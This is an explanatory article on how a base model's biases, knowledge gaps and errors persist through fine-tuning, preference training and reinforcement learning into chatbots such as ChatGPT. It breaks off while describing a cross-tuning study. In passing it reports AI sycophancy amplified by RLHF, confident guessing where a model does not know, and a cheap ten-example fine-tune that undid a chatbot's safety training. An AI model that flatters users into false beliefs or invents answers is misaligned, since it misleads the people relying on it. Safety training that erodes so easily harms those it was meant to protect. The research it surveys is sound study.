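# How a Base Model's Limitations Carry into ChatGPT and Other Chatbots

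## From one base model to many chatbots

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and others make rivals. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so most builders adapt a base model, which has already learned from a huge body of text. A single base model can therefore be used in many products and, in ChatGPT's case, reach hundreds of millions of people. Any fault in the base model may carry over to the products adapted from it.

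### How developers make a chatbot

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict words across billions of sentences. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example "instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model predicts the missing word, the training program compares the prediction with the original text, and the weights shift slightly to make the right word more likely next time. Several endings are plausible ("right", "around", "back"), so the model learns a probability for each. This is why the same question can bring different answers, as OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. Nobody writes facts or opinions into the model at this stage. It learns grammar, facts and some reasoning because they help it predict words, and OpenAI says it also learns some of the biases in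 the text.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The text is in many languages, "with strong English coverage". Its sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), private datasets, users' conversations with OpenAI's products, and synthetic text from earlier GPT models.

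After pretraining alone, a base model makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI describes such a model as capable of solving problems but hard to use and liable to produce inappropriate content. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns it into an assistant, usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. These datasets are much smaller than those used in pretraining, according to *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

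Preference training follows. The model writes several answers to one request and a person picks the best. People cannot judge every answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate their choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual mathematics (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training). The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers fit the scores so that

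probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. The chatbot then trains to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as, which is usually the instruction-tuned version of the base model. In the ideal case the outcome has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(β × score),

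where β measures how hard the developers push. The starting model's probabilities never leave the formula. On this account preference training makes some existing answers more likely and others less so, and an answer that the starting model would almost never give stays rare unless its score is very high.

Pretraining used to take about 100 times as much computing as the training that followed it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That ratio began to change around September 2024, when developers found productive ways to use far more computing for reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes this step. Epoch AI cites an estimate that computing for this kind of training could grow tenfold every four months. Fine-tuning is a much larger part of training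 for current models than it was for the ChatGPT of 2022, so findings about inheritance that rest on older models may not apply as well to current ones.

The last layer is the product, which builders shape without changing the weights. They write a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation. For example, the prompt for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" (OpenAI, *Where the goblins came from*, 2026). Such a prompt can change tone and could also slant answers, though OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. Builders may also connect the model to web search, company records or tools such as a calculator, and add filters that block harmful requests. Search gives the model new text to read but does not change the weights that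 interpret it.

### Three kinds of product

OpenAI controls every layer of ChatGPT. It can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon and fine-tune again within months or less. On 6 August 2026 it gave ChatGPT updated versions of its GPT-5.6 models while its coding product, Codex, stayed on the July versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Replacing the base model costs much more. As a rough illustration for GPT-4.5, Epoch AI puts pretraining at around $200 million and the later training at $2 million. A fault in the pretraining corpus may therefore go unfixed until the next base model, even when OpenAI knows about it.

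Other companies reach OpenAI's models through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to the model and receive its answers. They choose the model, write the prompt and supply the documents, while OpenAI and its competitors keep the weights. OpenAI has also let customers fine-tune models for particular tasks, within its safety measures. These customers cannot inspect the pretraining data or remove anything from it, but they can choose among providers. Fortune (2025) reported that Airbnb's customer service agent runs on 13 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, so a company's assistant may have several base models. Airbnb does not access all of these models through their makers. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company is not an Alibaba customer and sends it no data, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb's Chesky Says US is 'Misunderstanding' Use of Chinese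 AI* (2026). This is possible because Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to run.

Open weights also permit much deeper changes. AI Singapore, a national programme, had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B trained further for Southeast Asia. According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the original training used 36 trillion tokens across 119 languages and dialects, and the further training added 100 billion Southeast Asian tokens, which is about 0.3 per cent of the original amount. Alibaba Cloud says the extra text was meant to improve the handling of local expressions and regional knowledge. Together with the base model's own strengths, this small addition was enough to rank the new model first among open models under 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages, in an evaluation that AI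 Singapore itself ran.

Such a builder can change any weight, but it cannot easily tell what the other 99.7 per cent of the training put there, and new training can damage old abilities. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, on the same programme's work with Google's Gemma 3, names damage to old abilities as the main difficulty. To prevent it, the team had to mix new data carefully with the original kind. The builder also takes over duties that the original maker may have handled. AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, on a later Qwen derivative, warns that the model has had no safety alignment and leaves that to whoever deploys it.

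### The warning of 2021 and its restatement

Researchers worried about this arrangement before ChatGPT existed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a report by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, coined the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and serves as the basis for many applications. It observed that nearly all the best language systems of the day were adapted from a handful of such models. The report warned that although an improvement to one of those models helps everything built on it, "the defects of the foundation model are inherited by all the adapted models downstream".

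They argued first that a bias in one foundation model spreads widely because the same few models go into many applications. Second, because adaptation is "generally intended to be lightweight", they expected the foundation model to determine much of the harm that users meet. They separated intrinsic bias, a property of the foundation model that may be latent, from extrinsic harm, which appears only when somebody uses an adapted product. The abstract is blunter than the chapter on fairness, where they list adaptation data, modelling choices and the developers themselves as further sources of harm, call the link between training data and intrinsic bias unclear, and say that tracing a particular harm to its source will take new research. The phrase "inherited by all" is best read as a forecast, and the second step of the argument weakens as fine-tuning becomes more extensive.

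Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, restated the worry with a name and a formula. Catastrophic inheritance is the harm that reaches a downstream task from biased pretraining data:

CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down).

Here f stands for what pretraining does to a model M, given the data D_up and the training method A_up. The outer function g stands for the harm after someone adapts the resulting model with further data D_down and a further method A_down. The formula makes clear that the harm depends on both stages, but it leaves f and g unspecified, so it can't predict how much harm results. It comes from a position paper that relies on evidence from other people's studies, many of them on image models. One study it cites found that fine-tuned models inherited security weaknesses from the models beneath them only about half the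 time.

### What a base model can get wrong

Chen and colleagues sort the faults of pretraining data into low quality, skewed distribution and unethical content. Sorting them by the problems they cause in answers is more useful to chatbot users.

The content may be skewed. Euronews (2026) reported that researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute asked ChatGPT's 4o-mini model, now an old one, to compare countries on questions such as where people are happier or smarter, and analysed more than 20 million responses. Wealthy Western countries ranked higher. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) reports that the researchers blame uneven source material, which makes places with extensive English-language coverage look better. Euronews instead emphasised the mostly Western, white and male developers and owners. Testing a finished chatbot cannot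 show which explanation is right, since both would produce the same rankings.

Base models are weaker on subjects that appear rarely in their training data. Chen and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that links pictures with words and that some chatbots use to interpret images. Its developers collected at most 20,000 captioned images for each of 500,000 visual concepts, so that common concepts would not dominate the data. Many concepts had far fewer images than that, and products built on CLIP fail to recognise some of them.

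Performance also varies by language. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was about 18 per cent less accurate on medical questions in languages other than English. In *Is ChatGPT biased?*, OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT leans towards Western views and works best in English, and that some of its safeguards against harmful content have been tested only in English.

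Every base model also has a cut-off date, after which its training data ends. The first ChatGPT had no internet connection and had little information about events after 2021, as OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* still states. OpenAI crawled web pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026 and released it that September, leaving a gap of about four months. Web search provides much of the information missing from the training data since the cut-off.

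Systematic errors of judgement are harder to identify. OpenAI warns teachers that ChatGPT may unfairly judge students who are learning English as a second language. A model that knows every rule of grammar could still make this mistake by giving too much weight to fluency when assessing a student's thinking. Search would not correct this, and more training text might not either.

### Four things "inherited" can mean

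The claim that a chatbot's bias comes from the base model can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The simplest claim is that the limitation passes through fine-tuning unchanged. For example, training GPT-3.5 for dialogue taught it how to converse but did not extend its knowledge past the 2021 cut-off. Supporting the claim for a bias requires measuring it in both the base model and the finished chatbot and getting about the same result.

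A limitation can also remain in a chatbot's weights after it stops appearing in ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues worry that fine-tuning may hide a bias without removing it. They point to an experiment in which further training on just ten examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, damaged a chatbot's safety training. If so little training can bring unwanted behaviour back, the model probably still had the tendency, although the experiment does not show that it came from pretraining.

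The third claim is that fine-tuning amplifies tendencies the base model already had. Shapira and colleagues analyse this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose the starting model agrees with a certain false belief 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point above correction. With β set at 1, the formula for preference training raises agreement to about 40 per cent. If the model had agreed only once in a thousand times, the same reward would raise agreement to less than three in a thousand. Substantial amplification therefore requires both a starting model that already agrees fairly often and a reward that favours agreement. The reward can favour agreement because the people who compared the answers liked being agreed with. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and that behaviour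 drifted in every configuration they tried.

Finally, fine-tuning may introduce the fault. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to the reward for the Nerdy personality, which scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, but the habit spread to conversations without that setting. It then appeared in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but whose fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. In Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress the habit, and published a command for users who wanted to remove that instruction. The base model could surely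 produce the word already, but the tendency to overuse it seems to have come from fine-tuning.

The case also shows how a fault introduced by fine-tuning can pass to later models. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that wrote synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra, but does not say which stage of training used it. If such text is used in pretraining, a quirk that one model acquired in fine-tuning can become part of the next generation's base model.

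## Why fine-tuning can leave a base model's limits in place

Preference training penalizes a model for drifting from the version it started from, which is the main theoretical reason to expect a base model's skews to survive. The penalty's effect is simple enough to work out by hand.

### How the starting odds persist

For each request, the training program searches for the probabilities that make this quantity as large as possible:

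average reward − (1/β) × drift.

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability ÷ starting probability) over the new model's answers. It is zero if training changes nothing, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. That requires reward − (1/β) × log(new ÷ starting) to have the same value for every answer, and rearranging it gives the earlier formula for preference training, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write in full:

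p_new(y | x) = p_start(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here x is the request and y an answer, p_start and p_new are the answer's probabilities before and after training, r(x, y) is its reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising chatbots, gives the derivation in full, though its β is the weight of the penalty and so the inverse of the β used here. Z(x) is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

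new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose a user asks for a short story about a surgeon, and the starting model makes the surgeon a man 90 per cent of the time and a woman 10 per cent, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the raters care only about the prose, both kinds of story get the same reward and the exponential equals 1. The odds therefore stay at 9 to 1, even though training may have improved the stories in every way the raters noticed.

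Suppose that stories about women score higher, and that β times their advantage in score is 1. The odds fall to 9/e, or about 3.3 to 1, so the surgeon is still a man in about 77 per cent of stories. For even odds, β times the advantage must reach ln 9, or about 2.2. With β at 1, under the usual formula for fitting a reward model, people would have to choose the story about a woman 90 per cent of the time. With β at 10, they would have to choose it only about 55 per cent of the time. The formula therefore allows a skew to be removed, but predicts that it will persist where raters are indifferent to it, or where they object but developers set β low.

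An answer that starts with a probability of one in a million becomes as likely as the alternatives only when β times its advantage reaches about 13.8. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that an answer that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever its reward.

The starting model is usually the instruction-tuned one, so the 90 per cent in the example would already reflect any changes instruction tuning had made to the base model's habits. The reward may not be neutral either, because reward models inherit values from the base models they are built on, as Christian and colleagues found. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the starting model as a prior belief that the reward updates, and applies the same formula to human preferences and to automatic checks of correctness. It also acknowledges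 that the formula describes an optimum that many practical algorithms only approximate.

### Facts the base model never learned

A reward during fine-tuning can shift probability between answers, but it doesn't contain the answer to an obscure question. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a well-calibrated base model must invent certain kinds of fact at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that are asked questions and can reply "I don't know".

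The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. To estimate how much is missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of a sample that consists of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact bound, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability, is

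error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of facts seen once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question allows (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. If N is a billion and s is 20 per cent, the two middle terms together subtract only about one percentage point.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is roughly the gap between how often a model produces the statements it gives high probability and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it usually finds any rescaling of the probabilities that would improve the model's predictions. Fine-tuning has no such tendency, and Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models,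 since a program that answered from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent anything.

Fine-tuning can thus teach a model to admit that it doesn't know someone's birthday instead of giving a false one, but the user still doesn't get the birthday. Fine-tuned models often guess anyway, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the way developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guessed would outscore one that admitted uncertainty. They propose stating in each question how confident a model should be before it answers. At a threshold of 90 per cent, for example, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose nine and "I don't know" would score zero.

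The statistical floor on errors applies only to a narrow class of them. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a base model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent facts that tend to recur in its training text, such as references to books and articles. Those mistakes have other causes, including models that fit the data poorly and errors in the training text. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors learned from the training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

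Developers could instead try to teach the missing facts during fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model that is now several generations old. They asked the base model each question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples, and classed the fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

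The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them it made more mistakes about other things. Gekhman and colleagues trained one copy only on unknown facts. When they stopped its training early, at the point where it scored best on a separate set of questions, it correctly answered 95.6 per cent of test questions whose answers the base model had known well. After 50 passes through the data, it answered 55.8 per cent of them correctly. Stopping early avoided most of the damage, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

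Later work suggests that the damage is avoidable. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes it mainly to interference between similar facts. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about a place with a code for a name did no such harm. Self-distillation, which limits how far the model's outputs drift during training, let the model learn new facts and keep the old ones. AI Singapore's team mixed old data with new for much the same reason. The 2024 results are best read as a warning about careless fine-tuning, not as proof that fine-tuning can never add knowledge.

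### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Some researchers have gone further and suggested that fine-tuning adds hardly any knowledge. The idea comes from a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues on LIMA, a model that became a capable assistant after instruction tuning on just 1,000 examples. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment, by which they mean fine-tuning a model into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) collect further evidence in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Developers can adapt a model by training less than 1 per cent as many parameters as it contains, and a well-designed prompt can sometimes get a base model to follow instructions without further training.

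Critics replied that if the ability were already there, a little fine-tuning should bring out all of it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), who found that performance on many tasks keeps improving through extensive fine-tuning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base models and chatbots lies in a narrow set of stylistic words, but argues that reasoning ability is less superficial.

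The disagreement arises partly because the hypothesis does not define "knowledge". Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead measure the length of the shortest program that can use the model's weights to reach a given score on a task. The program may contain training examples, altered parameters or a prompt, so all three kinds of evidence can be compared on one scale. If a short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task must already be in the model.

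They tried this on three open models, with school mathematics, translation and instruction following as the tasks. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. Strong performance first became possible after pretraining, but reaching the pretrained models' best scores typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. This suggests that pretraining supplies much of the ability, which post-training then makes easy to reach.

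That is a weaker claim than LIMA's. The figures are upper limits, because nobody can compute the shortest possible program. They also measure only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, so a small file may have taken a long search and a lot of computation to produce.

Even if the hypothesis were right about knowledge, a base model's biases would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The training text contains many points of view, and fine-tuning could change a chatbot's slant by selecting one of them, without teaching it any new facts. Some biases appear only after fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if chatbots simply inherit their biases from base models.

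### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

The hypothesis predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts math or programming problems and a program checks the results. If this training only makes the model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already produce, then the base model limits what the finished chatbot can do.

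In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning leaves the base model's limits in place. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the trained models beat the base models they started from, but over tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read a base model's working on 25 of the hardest questions it had answered correctly in one test, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

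Such a ceiling can result from the way training uses rewards. The most common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a batch of attempts at the same problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A large enough reward could in theory raise an answer's probability from one in a million to one half, but the model will almost never produce that answer during training, so it will almost never receive the reward.

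In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) showed that small differences in how often a model already produces an output can greatly affect how well it learns to produce it. They rewarded several small models for producing an exact line from a film. A model that produced the line 3.5 per cent of the time at the start reached 99.9 per cent. Another that began at about 0.5 per cent reached only 10 per cent, and one that never produced the line at the start never learned it.

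Yet the same team also got past the barrier on a competition mathematics problem that a model initially solved about 4 per cent of the time. Rewarding only correct final answers raised this to about 10 per cent, whereas giving partial credit for useful steps raised it to 92 per cent. Some of the model's solutions took a different approach from the reference solution. The test is artificial, since it covered a single problem and the grader already knew which steps to reward. Still, it suggests that the all-or-nothing reward contributes to the ceiling, along with the base model.

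Other experiments had similar results under particular conditions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so that they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning brought no gain at 128 attempts on problems with 2 to 10 operations, the lengths used in pretraining. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the model's range, brought gains of up to 42 percentage points on harder problems. Reinforcement learning could also transfer the model's skills to a new type of setting if that setting appeared in 1 per cent of the pretraining data, but not if it appeared in 0.1 per cent or less. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, likewise found that models trained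 on a number puzzle learned to combine familiar steps in arrangements they had not met in training.

The results are harder to interpret with ordinary pretrained models. Cai and colleagues raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But they had first supplied teacher-written solutions to 20 hard problems in each of three rounds, so the gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, reports that its trained model did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. Sixteen attempts is a small number, though, since Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up.

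Post-training can make a model more reliable at tasks that involve tools, yet leave it unable to solve some that its base version sometimes could. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three benchmarks of such tasks. The results surprised the researchers, since base models have seen little text involving tools and training ought to help. In a simulated online shop, a base version of Google's Gemma 4 solved more than 85 per cent of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the finished version solved 56 per cent. Post-training raised the share of tasks solved on every attempt from zero to 26 per cent, but it also raised the share never solved from about 12 to 44 per cent. By the paper's measure, the base model gained more from repeated attempts in 36 of 42 comparisons. The researchers gave the base models simple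 instructions and a forgiving way to call tools, and they switched off extended reasoning in the finished models, so the comparison may understate the performance of products that normally reason at length.

A person using a chatbot usually sees one answer, so a rise in first-attempt accuracy is a real improvement for them, even if the base model could already produce every correct solution. A solution that turns up once in 128 attempts is of little use unless somebody can check every attempt.

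*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings by proposing that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, training can make them more common. If it has the component skills but never combines them, training may teach it to, though this can fail unless someone first supplies a few worked examples. If it lacks the skills themselves, it needs other training first. Qu tested this only on artificial tasks with three small models, but it fits most of the evidence above better than a simple yes or no on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. It also distinguishes a skewed preference between two answers the model already knows, which a reward can adjust, from a missing fact, which someone has to supply. Qu's three cases are hard to tell apart in real models because, as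 *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) observes, it is usually unclear whether a behaviour that appears after training was absent from the base model or merely rare.

### Where the theory stops

The odds formula depends on the drift penalty, which developers of reasoning models sometimes leave out. *DAPO* (2025), a published recipe for training these models, drops it on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains why this may be safe when a program can check the answers. A learned reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, so the penalty keeps the chatbot's answers close to them. An automatic check doesn't rely on training examples, so it stays reliable when the chatbot's answers change.

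*APO* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that training without the penalty improved reasoning faster but led to worse results on general benchmarks. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a heavier penalty stopped a theorem-proving model from getting worse when given many attempts, but brought little improvement over the base model.

Without a penalty, the mathematics doesn't keep two equally rewarded answers at their starting odds, so the surgeon in the story could drift either way. Clay and colleagues' experiments with random rewards show that this kind of drift can be large. A random reward favours no answer, so according to the formula it should leave the odds unchanged. Yet when they trained OLMo 3, an open model, with random rewards on 100 mathematics questions, its accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 86 to about 32 per cent. When they used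 a wide mixture of requests, it lost ability in every area. A Qwen model that was already strong in mathematics improved under similar treatment, apparently because the training reinforced answers it was likely to give anyway. Rewards that favour no answer may therefore pass on a skew, exaggerate it or damage the model.

Direct fine-tuning on examples can also teach a model to give an answer it did not give before. One of Clay and colleagues' models never produced the film line in 10,000 samples. After they fine-tuned it on a set of quotations, 20 per cent of which were that line, it produced the line 43 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 100 per cent. A developer can do the same for a neglected subject or viewpoint if they know what is missing and have enough good examples of it.

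Many developers now add mid-training between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model keeps learning to predict text, but from a narrower and better selection. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, devoting part of a fixed computing budget to mid-training beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percentage points on the hardest problems. Mid-training lets developers fill gaps before preference training begins, but it can also introduce new skews.

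Search and other tools change the request, x, on which every probability in the formula depends. When a chatbot retrieves a page, the page's text becomes part of x, so a birthday that had almost no chance of appearing can become the most likely answer even before any reward is applied. Kalai and colleagues' hypothetical program with a database avoids the error floor in a similar way. But search helps only if it finds a page that contains the fact, and the model still interprets that page with the weights it got from training.

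## Experiments that vary the base model

A chatbot can share a bias with its base model without having inherited it, because the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data may both contain the same prejudice. To tell the two sources apart, researchers have to change one and keep the other the same. They first tried this with classifiers, models that sort text or pictures into fixed categories, and got conflicting results.

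### The bias transfer hypothesis

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested what they called the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that social biases learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to guess people's occupations from online biographies and to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The occupation classifier correctly identified surgeons about 1.3 times as often when the original biography used "he" as when it used "she", even though the researchers had removed the pronouns from the text it was given. Stripping gender associations from the base model barely changed this gap. Adding random noise to the model, or skipping pretraining altogether, also left the pattern across occupations much the same.

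The fine-tuning data explained far more of the classifier's bias than the base model did. A 10 per cent rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5 per cent rise in the classifier's success on those biographies relative to "he" biographies. A large cut in the base model's bias went with a change of only 0.5 per cent. Yet pretraining made bias harder to remove. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment containing words such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data, a model without pretraining lost its bias against those words, but the pretrained model kept it. It labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, probably because of how people use the word on the web.

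Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, offer an explanation that fits this result, although they worked with pictures. Consider the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results. Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights by

−η × (p − y) × x,

where x is the list of features in one training example, y is the correct label (0 or 1), p is the probability the model gave to label 1, and η sets the size of the step. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes. Whatever the model learned about that feature in pretraining stays.

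Salman and colleagues found similar behaviour in real image models. They pretrained one model on pictures in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. After they fine-tuned it on pictures without people, it still relied on the presence of people to recognise dogs. In another test, they planted a bias by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures used in pretraining. Adding squares at random to the fine-tuning pictures removed this bias when fine-tuning could change every layer of the model, but some of the bias remained when only the last layer could change.

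Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained an image model to tell men from women, fine-tuned it to detect 11 other attributes of faces, and compared it with models whose pretraining had nothing to do with gender. With 1,024 fine-tuning pictures, the gender-pretrained model was more biased than the others on only four attributes. The difference faded with more data, after about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. A modest change to the gender balance of the fine-tuning pictures nearly halved the bias while maintaining accuracy.

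Wang and Russakovsky think their conclusion differs from that of Salman and colleagues mainly because Salman and colleagues froze most of the model's layers. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the bias about dogs and people survived even when every layer could change. The content of the fine-tuning data seems to matter at least as much. Training on pictures without people could not correct what the model had learned about people, but Wang and Russakovsky's pictures included both men and women, so training could correct what it had learned about gender.

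### From classifiers to chatbots

Steed and colleagues warned that their results might not extend beyond classification, and there are good reasons to expect chatbots to differ. A classifier gets a new output layer and is trained on thousands of labelled examples of the one task it will perform. A chatbot still produces text, as its base model did, and answers questions on subjects its fine-tuning data may barely mention. Many builders also adapt a chatbot only by writing a prompt. Size may also matter, since the largest RoBERTa has 355 million parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

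Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, add that many earlier studies measured bias differently before and after adaptation, which could hide a connection. Their own study used the same measure throughout. Each test sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to pick the occupation the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated the difference between how often the model picked it with a male pronoun and with a female one.

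These differences had a correlation of 0.99 between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B (1 would be a perfect match in pattern) and 0.98 between those of Falcon 40B. Their average size fell from about 41 to 34 percentage points in Mistral and from 31 to 29 in Falcon. Instruction tuning therefore weakened the stereotypes a little but left their pattern almost unchanged.

A prompt meant to discourage bias also had little effect, lowering the average difference in Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's open models, from about 28 points to 26. A more elaborate method, which first replaces the sensitive words with neutral placeholders, reduced the difference to about 6 points. But in Mistral and Falcon, the pattern of bias under that method still closely matched the original.

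Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause, and the correlation of 0.99 may not be due to inheritance. Llama's stereotypes matched the real proportions of men and women in American jobs. Two models with no training data in common could both reflect those proportions, and their stereotypes would then correlate. A better test is to fine-tune different base models on the same data and see whether they still differ.

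### Swapping instruction data between base models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) varied the base model with a method they call cross-tuning. They finetuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and an assistant, while Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a plain question-and-answer format. If biases come mainly from pretraining, models with the same base should have similar biases. If they come mainly from instruction data, the similarity should instead be between models finetuned on the same dataset.

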